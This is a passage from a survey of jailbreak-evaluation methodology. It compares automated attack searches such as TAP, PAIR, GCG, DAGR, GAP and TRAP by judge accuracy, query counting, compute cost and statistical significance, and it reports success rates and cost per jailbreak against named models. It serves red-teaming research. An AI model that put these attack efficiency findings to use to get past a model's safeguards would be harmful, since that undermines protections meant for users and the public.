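A more independent check made a much larger difference in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*. Franco had one model score responses during the search, then gave every apparent success to a panel of five models from five companies. A response counted as a jailbreak only if at least four of them agreed. The table shows the share of apparent successes that the panel confirmed. Dividing the confirmed success rate by that share gives the success rate based on the first model's scores alone.

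| Target and attack | Rate by the search's judge | Share the panel confirmed | Confirmed rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Opus 4.8, TAP | about 16% | 54.4% | 8.5% |
| Opus 4.8, PAIR | about 49% | 15.5% | 7.7% |
| Fable 5, TAP | about 8% | 59.9% | 5.0% |
| Fable 5, PAIR | about 16% | 29.6% | 4.7% |
| Fable 5.1, TAP | about 9% | 93.8% | 8.8% |

With the panel, TAP was slightly more successful than PAIR on both Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. Without it, PAIR would have looked three times as effective as TAP on Opus 4.8 and almost twice as effective on Fable 5. PAIR's settings allowed up to 96 queries per request and TAP's only 24, so the judge had more chances to wrongly count a harmless PAIR response as a success. PAIR was also tested on only part of the request list, so the comparison is rough.

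Surprisingly, the panel confirmed 93.8% of the attacker model's successes against Fable 5.1, even though the attacker judged its own attempts there. Franco doesn't explain this. The attacker may have been a strict judge, or Fable 5.1's harmful answers may have been easier to recognise.

A panel reviews only the responses that the search's judge accepted, so it cannot find jailbreaks that this judge missed. The success rate also depends on how many panel votes are required. For TAP and a one-shot persuasion attack combined, the rate on Opus 4.8 was 10.4% when one vote was enough, 5.8% when four were required and 1.4% when all five were required. Opus 4.8 looked like the weakest of the three models when one or two votes were required, and Fable 5.1 looked weakest when three or more were required.

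### Errors that differ between models

A judge that makes the same errors on every model would distort the scores but usually leave the ranking intact. Chouldechova and colleagues show what happens when the errors differ. If each request gets one response, the expected success rate is

measured rate = t × a + f × (1 − a)

where a is the true success rate, t is the share of jailbreaks that the judge accepts, and f is its false-positive rate. In their example, two models both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each. It still gives them scores of 60% and 46%. This happens, for instance, if it accepts 90% of jailbreaks and 30% of harmless responses from one model, but 76% and 16% from the other.

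The formula also shows why a single margin of error can mislead. *ATTCK-R* estimates a false-positive rate of 12% and a false-negative rate of 15% for its judge, and converts them into an error of about 2.5 percentage points in the success rate. With those error rates, a true success rate of 5% would be measured as 16%, and a true rate of 90% as 78%. The false positives and false negatives cancel out only when the true rate is near 44%.

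Chouldechova and colleagues cite a case in which two judges often mistook Claude 2.1's particular style of safe response for compliance, an error they rarely made with other models. In another test, a rule-based judge gave success rates of 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge gave 64% and 36%, reversing their order. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting a judge's accuracy separately for each target and attack.

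The verdict can also depend on how much of the response the judge receives. The TAP and PAIR experiments cut responses off at 150 tokens, or roughly 110 words, so the judge received only the beginning of a long answer. Franco read a sample of confirmed jailbreaks of Fable 5.1 and found that about a fifth began with a refusal, a warning or an educational framing, and then supplied what the attacker wanted. A judge given only the opening would have rejected many of these. Franco and colleagues give their judge up to 1,024 tokens.

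### Recent checks against human labels

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) is the most critical study of these judges. Its researchers attacked four open models on 100 HarmBench requests with five methods, including PAIR but not TAP, and collected 6,642 human labels. They labelled only responses that an automatic classifier had already flagged as harmful. People found 1,437 of these harmful and 5,205 harmless, so only 22% of the flagged responses were real jailbreaks. (The paper prints the two percentages the wrong way round, but its other figures fit the counts.)

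The researchers tested four other judges on a balanced set of these responses and found an average accuracy of about 57%, compared with 50% for guessing. This figure understates how well the judges do on ordinary responses, because the set left out the plain refusals that any judge gets right. But a search ends when a response is flagged, so errors among flagged responses matter most for a success rate.

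Combining the four judges didn't solve the problem, because they sometimes agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong. This is a reason to be cautious about panels in general, although Franco's panel used much larger models than the ones in this study.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged responses for each request instead of stopping at the first. If 22% of flagged responses are real jailbreaks and the errors are independent, a set of ten contains at least one real jailbreak about 92% of the time. That chance would be lower if errors cluster on particular requests. Collecting the extra responses also takes more queries than stopping early.

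*AI Security Leaderboard* reports better results for a judge that combines three evaluators. The judge agreed with human labels on 89.0% of 600 jailbreak attempts, and its false-positive rate was below 5% for every model. Its main weakness was missing successful jailbreaks, including 33% of those in biology and 11.4% of those in cybersecurity. Its scores could therefore make models look safer than they are in biology, where a successful jailbreak might do great harm. The human labelers were not experts in these subjects, which adds some uncertainty to both miss rates.

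### Graded harmfulness

A yes-or-no judgement counts a barely useful answer the same as a complete one if both pass. StrongREJECT, a rubric from 2024, instead scores each response from 0 to 1. A refusal scores 0. For any other response, the judge rates how specific and how convincing it is, and the score is the rescaled average of these ratings. Incoherent or empty answers score close to 0, even though they aren't refusals.

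He and colleagues used both kinds of scoring for TAP on the 100 JailbreakBench requests, with a limit of 20 queries per request and GPT-4o as the judge for both. They graded the first successful response, or the response to the last query if TAP failed, and averaged the scores over all the requests.

| Target | Success rate | Mean StrongREJECT score | Lowest possible mean score for the failures |
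|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 0.514 | 0.03 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12% | 0.184 | 0.07 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43% | 0.584 | 0.27 |

The last column is calculated from the other two. Even with perfect scores, the 43 successes on Claude Sonnet 4.6 would contribute only 0.43 to the mean. At least 0.154 must come from the 57 failures, which therefore averaged at least 0.27. Many of them must have contained something that GPT-4o rated as specific and convincing, even though it judged them to be failures. They may have been partial jailbreaks, or safe answers that discussed the topic in detail.

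GPT-5 was the easiest of the three models to jailbreak by success rate, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the easiest by mean score. The difference between 50% and 43% could be due to chance with 100 requests. The ranking of the attacks also changed with the measure. ReNeLLM, which rewrites requests and places them in fixed scenarios, and TAP both had an average success rate of about 35% across these models, but TAP's mean score was 0.427 and ReNeLLM's was 0.329.

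Graded scoring still produces false positives. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, a fine-tuned version of StrongREJECT flagged the responses, and people judged 78% of those it scored above 0.5 to be harmless. The rubric also rates how convincing an answer is, so fluent instructions that would not work can still get a high score.

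## How queries are counted

Papers on jailbreak tests count queries differently. Chao and colleagues average only over the requests on which PAIR succeeded, while Mehrotra and colleagues average over every request, including those on which the search failed. This choice can double the average number of queries reported for the same attack on the same model.

### Five measures of one search

Suppose a tester gives an attack four requests and allows ten queries for each. The attack breaks the first request on its first query, the second on its third and the third on its eighth. It fails on the fourth after using all ten. In total, it sends 22 queries, 12 of them on the three requests it breaks.

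| Measure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---:|
| Queries per success | Queries used on successes ÷ successes | 12 ÷ 3 = 4 |
| Mean queries per request | All queries sent ÷ requests | 22 ÷ 4 = 5.5 |
| Average queries under a cap of B | (Queries used on successes + B × failures) ÷ requests | (12 + 10) ÷ 4 = 5.5 |
| Expected queries for one success | All queries sent ÷ successes | 22 ÷ 3 = 7.3 |
| ASR@B | Requests broken within B queries ÷ requests | 25% at B = 1, 50% at B = 5, 75% at B = 10 |

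Queries per success is the number of queries in a successful search, and it ignores failed searches. Mehrotra and colleagues chose mean queries per request because it predicts how many queries a tester would send for a new list of requests. A provider that monitors accounts would care more about the expected queries for one success, which measures the suspicious traffic behind each harmful answer. ASR@B is the share of requests an attacker could get answered with B attempts at each.

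The second and third measures are equal in the example only because the failed search used its whole allowance. They differ when a search stops early. TAP averaged 66.4 queries on Llama-2-7B, but counting each of its 48 failures as the maximum of 340 queries would raise the average to at least 326. He and colleagues use this capped average to compare attacks with the same allowance, which is reasonable. They omit it for attacks with a fixed list of templates, because an attack with eight templates stops after eight queries whatever the cap.

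The capped average also follows from the success rates. A request needs its sixth query only if the first five have failed, so the share of requests that use a sixth query is 1 − ASR@5. Adding up these shares gives

average queries under a cap of B = (1 − ASR@0) + (1 − ASR@1) + … + (1 − ASR@(B − 1))

where ASR@0 is zero. A paper that reports ASR at every budget has therefore also reported the average. The reverse is not true, since an attack that breaks half of its requests at once and then stalls can have the same average as one that improves steadily.

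### Converting PAIR's figure

In the 2024 revision of their paper, Chao and colleagues report that PAIR broke 48% of the JailbreakBench requests on GPT-4, with 23.7 queries per success. PAIR could send at most 90 queries per request. If every failed search used all 90, the totals for 100 requests are:

- 48 successes at 23.7 queries each, or about 1,138 queries
- 52 failures at 90 queries each, or 4,680 queries

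PAIR therefore used about 5,818 queries in total, or 58 per request and 121 per success. Four-fifths of them went to requests on which it failed, and the published average of 23.7 excludes those queries.

The general conversion, for a success rate p, queries per success q and a cap B, is

mean queries per request = p × q + (1 − p) × B

expected queries for one success = q + B × (1 − p) ÷ p

The figure of 121 applies to an attacker who would accept an answer to any of the 100 requests, not to one who wants a particular answer. Fifty-two of the requests remained unanswered after 90 queries each, and the experiment does not show how many more they would have needed.

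Both converted figures also depend on the query cap. If PAIR had been allowed 900 queries per request and had succeeded on no further requests, the mean would have risen to about 479 queries per request, and the number of queries per success to about 999. Neither figure is comparable with one from a test with a different cap.

More seriously, queries per success can make a resistant model look easy to jailbreak, because it leaves out the queries spent on failures. In the first version of the PAIR paper, PAIR succeeded on 31 of 50 requests on GPT-4 at 16.6 queries per success, and on 3 of 50 on Claude 2 at 17.7. If each failure is counted as 60 queries, the cap in that version, one success took about 53 queries on GPT-4 and 958 on Claude 2.

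### Why TAP's developers report higher counts for PAIR

When Mehrotra and colleagues ran PAIR on GPT-4 themselves, it succeeded 60% of the time, close to the original 62%, but averaged 39.6 queries instead of 16.6. They explain the difference in averages by saying that the original seems to cover only successes. To test this explanation, the table shows the original figures converted to means per request, again with a cap of 60.

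| Target | Original success rate | Original queries per success | Converted to a mean per request | Success rate in the rerun | Mean per request in the rerun |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Vicuna-13B | 100% | 11.9 | 11.9 | 94% | 14.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 60% | 15.6 | 33.4 | 56% | 37.7 |
| GPT-4 | 62% | 16.6 | 33.1 | 60% | 39.6 |
| PaLM-2 | 72% | 14.6 | 27.3 | 86% | 27.6 |
| Llama-2-7B | 10% | 33.8 | 57.4 | 0% | 60.0 |

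The definition explains most of the difference. On GPT-4, it accounts for about 16 of the 23 extra queries. The rest arises because successes took more queries in the rerun, about 26 each when the same arithmetic is reversed. For Vicuna, that calculation gives 11.8, almost exactly the original figure. Vicuna is an open model with fixed weights, while OpenAI can update GPT-4, so this pattern fits Mehrotra and colleagues' suggestion that changes in the models contributed. Random variation in the attacker could also explain the pattern.

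One of the TAP paper's comparisons also seems to mix the two definitions. Mehrotra and colleagues tested models behind Llama Guard, which replaced any response it classified as unsafe with a refusal, and wrote that TAP sent more queries than PAIR in this setting. For GPT-4 Turbo, they report that PAIR had a 22% success rate and a mean of 15.3 queries. If each failure had used 60 queries, the failures alone would have brought the mean to at least 46.8.

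Unless failed searches stopped early, PAIR's figure of 15.3 queries must be an average over successful searches only, while TAP's figure of 33.9 includes failures. Including PAIR's failures would raise its mean to about 50, which is more than TAP's. PAIR's figures for five other guarded models are too low for the same reason, and including failures reverses the comparison on four of them.

### What to include in the count

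He et al. count every independently generated response as a query. This rule settles most cases, but a few need more thought.

A prompt counts as a query even if the target refuses to answer it. Leaving out refusals would understate the number of queries an attack used, especially on the best-defended models, because those refuse most often. If a target refused nine prompts for every one it answered, the reported count would be a tenth of the true one.

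Prompts that a filter blocks before the model reads them should count too. A strict reading of He and colleagues' rule would leave them out because the model never generates a response, but the provider has still received them, and a blocked prompt could lead to a warning. If an attack sends 100 prompts per success and a filter blocks 60 of them, omitting the blocked prompts lowers the reported count to 40. A tester can reasonably leave out connection errors, as long as the prompt never reached the provider.

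Queries are easy to undercount when an interface returns several responses to one prompt. Suppose each response has an independent 5% chance of being a jailbreak. A batch of ten contains at least one jailbreak with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Counting the batch as a single query would give a 40% success rate at one query, eight times the true rate. Repeated runs also need to be counted in full. When Mehrotra and colleagues ran TAP without branching 40 times per request, they needed to count the queries from all 40 runs, not just the successful one.

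Exploratory runs are the hardest to count because they happen before the reported experiment. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) gives the extreme example of a look-up table of ready-made jailbreaks, which would seem to need no computation. It notes that some sophisticated attacks also start from ready-made prompts or suffixes, which hides part of the computation they required.

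How much exploration adds depends on how often the attacker reuses what it found:

cost per request = exploratory queries ÷ number of requests + queries for each request

If 10,000 exploratory queries produce a template that then works on the first try for every request, the average is 101 queries per request over 100 requests, but only 1.1 over 100,000. Both averages are correct, so a paper should report the exploratory total separately and let readers divide it by the number of requests they have in mind.

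The published query count for GCG, a gradient-based attack, differs between two versions of the PAIR paper. The first version reports 256,000 queries on Vicuna and Llama-2, while an appendix to the revision reports 5,120 for the same models, with the same success rates. The smaller number is exactly 256,000 divided by 50, the number of requests, so Chao and colleagues seem to have divided the queries from one search across all the requests. That would be right for a single string that works on every request, but the first version describes a separate string for each.

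Developing PAIR and TAP also took exploratory queries. Chao and colleagues tried different chain lengths on GPT-3.5 and different attacker instructions on PaLM-2, and PAIR's reported averages don't include those queries. The PaLM-2 tests used the same 50 requests as the main experiment, so PAIR's design could have been fitted to those requests. Mehrotra and colleagues guarded against this by writing 123 new requests after finishing their experiments on the first list. TAP gave similar results on the new requests, which is some evidence that tuning had not inflated its scores.

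### Attacker calls, judge calls, tokens and money

Query counts leave out calls to the attacker and the judge, and the number of these supporting calls differs between methods. PAIR makes two for each query to the target, one to the attacker and one to the judge. For TAP, the number depends on how many of the attacker's prompts the evaluator discards as off-topic. If it discards half, each query to the target requires two attacker calls, two off-topic checks and one judge call, for a total of five.

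Some attacks send fewer queries to the target but make many more calls to the attacker model. ReNeLLM screens its rewritten prompts before sending any to the target, and may keep calling the attacker model until one passes. He and colleagues therefore count attacker calls separately. Someone running a small open model on their own computer can make thousands of these calls without any provider seeing them.

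Queries also vary in length. The popular handmade templates that Chao and colleagues tested contain 400 to 1,000 tokens each, many times more than a plain request. Providers usually charge by the token, so two attacks with equal query counts can cost very different amounts. Mehrotra and colleagues tried to keep token counts similar for TAP and PAIR.

TAP reportedly cost less than $3 per request, with GPT-4 as the evaluator and targets that included GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus. It had a 60% success rate on Claude 3 Opus, so each success there cost less than $5 on average. These figures are from 2023 and 2024, and both prices and models have changed since.

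The revised PAIR paper gives a cost of $0.026 and a time of 34 seconds for attacks on Vicuna. PAIR was not necessarily a hundred times cheaper than TAP, because TAP's $3 is an upper limit rather than an average, Vicuna is an open model that can be jailbroken in a few queries, and PAIR's judge in the revision was also an open model.

### The case for counting computation

Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, argue that query counts treat very different attempts as equal. They want a measure like the "work factor" in computer security, which is the amount of computation needed to break a system. They give the example of two models with a success rate of 100%, one that complies at once and one that complies on the tenth attempt. A query count would also distinguish these two models. Measuring computation adds information when attempts require different amounts of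 it, as a fixed template and a round of GCG do.

The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, a single step of arithmetic. Running text through a language model takes about

FLOPs = 2 × parameters × tokens

and computing gradients takes about twice as much again. Ehghaghi and colleagues add up these costs for every model involved in an attempt. A fixed template needs one response from the target and one judge call. PAIR adds an attacker call. GCG has no attacker model, but each round runs 128 candidate strings through the target and computes gradients, which the researchers count as three more runs.

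They tested these three attacks on ten open models, with up to ten attempts per request and ten repetitions of each experiment. The main results come from the 200 standard HarmBench requests, and the models ranked in nearly the same order on the 100 JailbreakBench requests. The table gives the average computation per request, in trillions of FLOPs, by the time an attack had succeeded on half the requests, with the success rate after ten attempts in brackets.

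| Target | Fixed templates | PAIR | GCG |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tulu 3 8B, before fine-tuning | 9.2 (100%) | 11.2 (100%) | 59.3 (100%) |
| Tulu 3 8B, after the first stage | 52.4 (50%) | Not reached (42%) | Not reached (31%) |
| Tulu 3 8B, after the last stage | 25.7 (90%) | 72.4 (79%) | 503.6 (54%) |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 8.2 (99%) | 15.5 (99%) | 20.0 (99%) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 22.8 (94%) | 38.9 (97%) | 399.7 (73%) |

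The first row best shows why the method is useful. All three attacks broke every request within ten attempts, so their success rates are equal, but GCG needed about six times as much computation as the templates to break half of the requests.

Measuring computation added less when comparing models under a single attack. The success rates had already shown that Tulu 3 was most resistant after its first stage of fine-tuning and became weaker later. In another test, safety training lowered the templates' success rate on Qwen3-4B only from 86% to 83%, and raised the computation needed for the attack to succeed on half the requests by about 16%. On the safety-trained version, the computation needed also varied about fivefold between kinds of harm, with harassment and cybercrime at the two extremes.

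Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran (2026), in *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models*, also measured attacks in FLOPs. They compared four types: optimisation of the kind GCG uses, refinement by prompting, repeated sampling with selection of the best result, and genetic algorithms, which mutate and recombine prompts. For each, they fitted a curve in which success rises quickly with computation and then levels off. The simplest curve of this shape is

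success = ceiling × (1 − e^(−C/k))

where C is the computation spent and k sets the speed. The attack reaches 63% of its ceiling when C equals k, and 95% when C is three times k. A fit like this separates an attack that is slow from one that can never break more than a certain share of the requests, which a single success rate cannot do.

Attacks based on prompting tended to be the most efficient. Wang and colleagues started prompting and optimisation attacks from the same state and found that prompting improved the prompt more effectively. Both papers therefore rank GCG-style attacks as inefficient, at least on open models. Attacks typically succeeded more easily on requests for misinformation than on other harmful requests.

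### Problems with the computation figures

The compute totals from Ehghaghi and colleagues include the judge, which accounts for most of the compute when the target is small. A 320-token response from the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model takes about 0.32 trillion FLOPs, so ten responses take 3.2 trillion. The templates needed 8.2 trillion FLOPs to break half of the requests, so at least 5 trillion must have come from the 8-billion-parameter judge. A real attacker could use a smaller judge or read the answers themselves.

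The absolute values are also doubtful. The paper gives the judge's input as at least 1,800 tokens on average. By the paper's formula, one such call takes about 29 trillion FLOPs, more than three times the published total for the whole attack. The GCG total for Tulu 3 before fine-tuning is too low by a similar factor. If the same error affects all the figures, the ratios between attacks could still be right.

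Model size also complicates the comparison. GCG needed 20 times as much computation on the 7B Qwen model as on the 0.5B one. By the paper's formula, however, each round takes about five times as much computation on the larger model because of its size. Only the remaining factor of about four reflects extra rounds, and so greater resistance. When the target runs on a provider's computers, the provider does this extra computation, and the attacker bears the cost only through the price the provider charges.

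The attacks were also much smaller than usual. GCG ran for ten rounds of 128 candidates, or 1,280 trials, compared with 256,000 in Chao and colleagues' experiment. Ehghaghi and colleagues count each round as one query, while Chao and colleagues count each candidate. PAIR ran as one chain of up to ten rounds instead of 30 chains of three. The results therefore show how many queries these attacks use at the start of a search, but little about their full strength.

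### Closed models and unequal exposure

He and colleagues object to using computation as the main measure, partly because outsiders cannot calculate it for a closed model. The formula needs a parameter count that the companies don't publish.

The other objection is that attacks using the same amount of computation can carry different risks of detection. By the formula above, one round of GCG on an attacker's own copy of an 8-billion-parameter model takes about 210 trillion FLOPs, not counting the judge. The same computation would produce about 52 responses of 250 tokens from a model of that size. The GCG round sends nothing to a provider, whereas requesting the responses sends a provider 52 suspicious prompts. A measure that treats the two as equal leaves out the risk of detection, which may be the attacker's main constraint when the model is closed.

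Ehghaghi and colleagues' strongest argument for counting FLOPs is that they do not depend on the hardware and can be used to estimate energy, time and money. This works for an attacker who runs every model involved, but less well for one who pays a provider, because prices need not follow computation. Ehghaghi and colleagues acknowledge that FLOP counts leave out practical limits such as memory and delay, and that they have not tested closed models.

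Whether queries or computation is the better measure depends on who runs the target. Someone attacking an open model on private hardware faces no monitoring or query limits, so computation is the main constraint. For a model behind a commercial interface, queries are the better primary measure, with attacker calls listed separately because an attack that sends few queries may still use a lot of computation elsewhere.

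## The published comparisons of tree and chain search

In the original comparison of tree and chain search, TAP succeeded more often than PAIR on all nine targets and used fewer queries on most of them. TAP also ranks above PAIR in most later comparisons, but the success rates reported for both methods vary widely. Those for TAP on GPT-4o, for example, range from 20% to 94%.

### The original experiment

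Mehrotra and colleagues ran both methods on the 50 requests in the AdvBench subset, with Vicuna-13B as the attacker and GPT-4 as the judge. The targets date from 2023 and 2024, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. The last two columns of the table show the expected number of queries for one success, calculated as the mean queries per request divided by the success rate.

| Target | TAP success | PAIR success | TAP mean queries | PAIR mean queries | TAP queries for one success | PAIR queries for one success |
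|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Vicuna-13B | 98% | 94% | 11.8 | 14.7 | 12 | 16 |
| Llama-2-7B | 4% | 0% | 66.4 | 60.0 | 1,660 | No successes |
| GPT-3.5 | 76% | 56% | 23.1 | 37.7 | 30 | 67 |
| GPT-4 | 90% | 60% | 28.8 | 39.6 | 32 | 66 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 84% | 44% | 22.5 | 47.1 | 27 | 107 |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 78% | 16.2 | 40.3 | 17 | 52 |
| PaLM-2 | 98% | 86% | 16.2 | 27.6 | 17 | 32 |
| Gemini Pro | 96% | 81% | 12.4 | 11.3 | 13 | 14 |
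| Claude 3 Opus | 60% | 24% | 116.2 | 55.0 | 194 | 229 |

TAP succeeded more often and used fewer queries on six of the nine targets. The exceptions are Gemini Pro, Claude 3 Opus and Llama-2-7B. Both methods nearly always failed on Llama-2-7B.

The Gemini Pro exception is probably an error. PAIR failed on 19% of the requests to that model, and if each failure used 60 queries, the failures alone would add 11.4 queries to the mean, more than the published total of 11.3. The published figure therefore seems to leave out failed searches, as PAIR's figures for guarded models do. Including them would raise PAIR's mean to about 21 queries, well above TAP's. The 81% success rate is also strange, because 50 requests can produce only even percentages.

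Claude 3 Opus is an exception to the paper's general claim that TAP finds more jailbreaks with fewer queries. TAP succeeded on 30 requests and PAIR on 12, but TAP sent more than twice as many queries. TAP still needed slightly fewer queries for each success, 194 compared with 229. A tester who repeated PAIR on the requests it failed would need about 137 queries per request to reach TAP's 60% success rate, compared with the 116 TAP used, even if PAIR did as well on those harder requests as on the full list.

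This small advantage depends on the judge. When people scored the same responses, the success rates on Claude 3 Opus fell to 42% for TAP and 22% for PAIR, and TAP needed 277 queries per success compared with 250 for PAIR. On GPT-4, TAP still needed clearly fewer queries per success under human scoring, 39 compared with 66 for PAIR.

### How much 50 requests can show

If the 50 requests were a random sample, the 95% confidence intervals on GPT-4 would be about 79% to 96% for TAP and 46% to 72% for PAIR. These intervals do not overlap, so TAP's lead is unlikely to be due to chance. The same is true on GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus. The intervals overlap on the other six targets, including GPT-4o, where they are 84% to 98% for TAP and 65% to 87% for PAIR. Two methods can differ even when their intervals overlap, but the evidence is weaker.

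This calculation treats the two methods as if they had been tested on different requests, but both were tested on the same 50. A paired comparison would take this into account by counting only the requests that one method breaks and the other doesn't, because the rest don't help decide which method is better.

On GPT-4o, TAP broke 47 requests and PAIR broke 39. If TAP broke every request that PAIR did, it also broke eight that PAIR missed. Two equally good methods would produce such a one-sided split with probability 2 × (1/2)⁸, or about 0.8%. But the totals would be the same if PAIR broke the three requests that TAP missed, and TAP broke 11 that PAIR missed. Chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 6% of the time. A list of results for each request would have shown the actual split. On GPT-4 the lack of such a list matters less, because the split least favourable to TAP is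 20 to 5, and chance would produce one at least that uneven only about 0.4% of the time.

TAP won all nine comparisons, and this agreement between targets is further evidence in its favor. The comparisons share their requests, attacker and judge, so the evidence is weaker than the 1 in 512 chance of winning nine independent coin tosses would suggest.

Scores can also vary between runs on the same requests. In *TRAP*, Mirbagheri and Sadeghzadeh (2026) ran their search three times on 30 requests against GPT-4o mini, and its success rate was 43% in two runs and 53% in the other. A difference of ten percentage points between two methods, each run once on a short list, could therefore come from the attacker's randomness.

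### The held-out requests

Mehrotra and colleagues wrote another 123 requests after their main experiments and used them to test TAP and PAIR on seven of the nine targets. TAP again did better on six and tied with PAIR at 99% on Vicuna-13B. On GPT-4, TAP had a success rate of 89% with 28.7 queries per request, and PAIR had 60% with 46.4. Both GPT-4 success rates were almost the same as in the main experiments.

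The longer list narrows the ranges on GPT-4 to about 82% to 93% for TAP and 51% to 68% for PAIR. The ranges on GPT-3.5 overlapped on the first list but no longer overlap on the second, where they are 84% to 94% for TAP and 65% to 80% for PAIR.

The new requests, however, are variants of the original 50, written by an uncensored language model. The researchers used only categories that already contained at least three requests and kept the variants that fitted their category, so the second list covers no new subjects. Variants of one request also tend to succeed or fail together, so 123 of them carry less information than 123 unrelated requests. This test did not include GPT-4o or Claude 3 Opus, so the one clear exception to TAP's lower query counts was never checked on a second list.

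### Why PAIR's figures differ between the two papers

The 2024 revision of the PAIR paper reports a 48% success rate for PAIR on GPT-4 and the TAP paper reports 60%, but the two experiments differed in almost every way.

| | PAIR paper, 2024 revision | TAP paper |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 100 from JailbreakBench | 50 from AdvBench |
| Attacker | Mixtral 8x7B | Vicuna-13B |
| Judge | Llama Guard | GPT-4 |
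| Model listed as GPT-4 | GPT-4-0125-preview | GPT-4-0613 |
| Most queries per request | 90 | Apparently 60 |
| Average query count | Successes only | All requests |

The difference in model names is the easiest to miss. Chao and colleagues list one model version as GPT-4 among their targets but call the same version GPT-4 Turbo when they use it as a judge. The closest match in the TAP paper is therefore PAIR's 44% on an earlier version of GPT-4 Turbo. The 48% and 44% figures are close partly by luck, because the other differences have opposite effects. Llama Guard missed about half of the real jailbreaks in its accuracy test, which lowers the success rate, while the larger query limit raises it.

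The TAP paper compares TAP and PAIR using the same requests, attacker and judge. That comparison is much more reliable than setting TAP's 90% on GPT-4 beside PAIR's 48%, a difference that can't be credited entirely to the tree.

### The claim of 12.9% of the queries

Many later papers use TAP as a baseline and report large improvements. Zhao, Ben-Levi and colleagues (2024), in *Diversity Helps Jailbreak Large Language Models*, report success rates up to 62.83% higher than those of existing methods, with 12.9% of the queries. Their search, DAGR, runs for at most five rounds and in each one generates a prompt that differs as much as possible from earlier ones, followed by five close variants.

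The two headline numbers compare DAGR with AutoDAN and PAIR, not with TAP. The 12.9% comes from Mistral-7B, where DAGR averaged 19.06 queries and AutoDAN, a genetic algorithm, averaged 147.65. AutoDAN's success rate there was slightly higher, at 100% compared with 99.3%. The 62.83 is the difference in percentage points between DAGR and PAIR on Llama-2-7B. No single result in the paper combines the two numbers.

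DAGR's results against TAP look even better. On the 200 HarmBench requests, with Mistral-7B as the target, DAGR had a success rate of 99% with an average of 19 queries, and TAP had 32% with 429. Zhao and colleagues count every call to the attacker, judge and target as a query, so TAP's average can exceed 340, the most queries it can send to a target in ten rounds.

The paper also limited every method to 15 minutes per request. In a separate test of 20 requests without the limit, TAP took an average of 74 minutes on GPT-3.5, PAIR took 17 and DAGR took less than four. The limit therefore cut off most of a typical TAP search but hardly affected DAGR. TAP would probably have found more jailbreaks with more time.

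All three searches used GPT-3.5 as both attacker and judge, and GPT-3.5 had worked poorly as TAP's judge in the original paper's tests. But the choice of judge does not fully explain TAP's low scores. When Zhao and colleagues switched the judge to GPT-4 on a smaller set of requests, TAP's success rate on GPT-3.5 rose from 4% to 32%, still far below the 76% in the original paper. PAIR's rate rose from 22% to 76% and DAGR's from 78% to 84%.

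PAIR beat TAP on every target in the paper's main tables, the reverse of the original result. The time limit is a likely reason, since PAIR's searches are much shorter. These results are evidence that DAGR is fast and does well with a cheap judge, but they are weak evidence about whether a tree works better than separate chains when both have time to finish.

### Searches that learn from earlier requests

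TAP starts from scratch on each request. GAP, from Schwartz, Bespalov and colleagues' *Graph of Attacks with Pruning* (2025), instead keeps a shared record of successful attempts from earlier requests and all branches of the current search. It shows the best of these attempts to the attacker. The table gives success rates on the 50 AdvBench requests, with mean queries in brackets.

| Target | TAP, Vicuna-13B attacker | GAP, Vicuna-13B attacker | GAP, Mistral 123B attacker |
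|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-3.5 | 78% (26.3) | 92% (14.2) | 96% (10.4) |
| Gemma 2 9B | 74% (14.5) | 96% (6.7) | 100% (4.2) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 96% (16.4) | 96% (11.6) | 100% (6.7) |

The paper's headline 62.7% reduction in queries comes from the last column, where GAP also had a much larger attacker model than TAP. With the same attacker, GAP used 43% fewer queries than TAP, and the average success rate rose from 83% to 95%. Most of that rise came from Gemma, since the two methods tied on Qwen and differed by only seven requests on GPT-3.5.

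GAP's results also depend on the length and variety of the list of requests. Its later searches benefit from what worked earlier, so an average over 50 similar requests overstates how well it would do on only one. The comparison does not separate this benefit from the benefit of sharing information between branches, so it is not clear that a graph beats a tree on a single request.

Mirbagheri and Sadeghzadeh's method, TRAP, starts with a fixed collection of 164 known attack strategies, arranged in a tree, and uses the judge's scores to learn which ones work on the target. It allows ten queries per request. Across all 520 AdvBench requests, TRAP's success rate was between 46% and 98% on six recent models, while TAP's was between 4% and 32%. Every method scored 0% on the seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI.

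TRAP's tree explains little of this lead. In one test, TRAP used the same 36 strategies in a tree and in a flat list, with 52 requests per target for each version. Across the six models with any successes, the tree version succeeded on 247 of 312 requests and the flat version on 241. TRAP's main advantage over TAP is more likely its collection of proven strategies, which TAP's attacker would have to devise again for each request.

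The scores may also be biased towards TRAP, because the judge that produced them also guided TRAP's learning. That judge was less accurate than some alternatives. Measured against human labels, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on jailbreaks and on harmless responses) was 0.74, compared with 0.92 for the HarmBench classifier. When the researchers rescored responses from two targets with nine judges, no attack came first under all nine.

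TRAP's baselines are more useful for comparing tree and chain search than its own scores. TAP, the tree search, beat PAIR, the chain search, on all six models where either succeeded, for instance by 25% to 9% on DeepSeek V3.2 and 17% to 5% on GPT-4o mini. With 520 requests, sampling error is too small to explain such gaps. However, the researchers kept each method's original settings and did not equalise the number of queries.

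### Trees of conversations

Some newer searches build a tree of conversations rather than a tree of single prompts. *Tempest* and similar attacks can use the target's earlier replies within the same conversation, which neither TAP nor PAIR does. *MT-JailBench* (2026), a benchmark for such attacks, warns that a higher success rate may come from better prompts, better steering of the conversation or a larger search budget.

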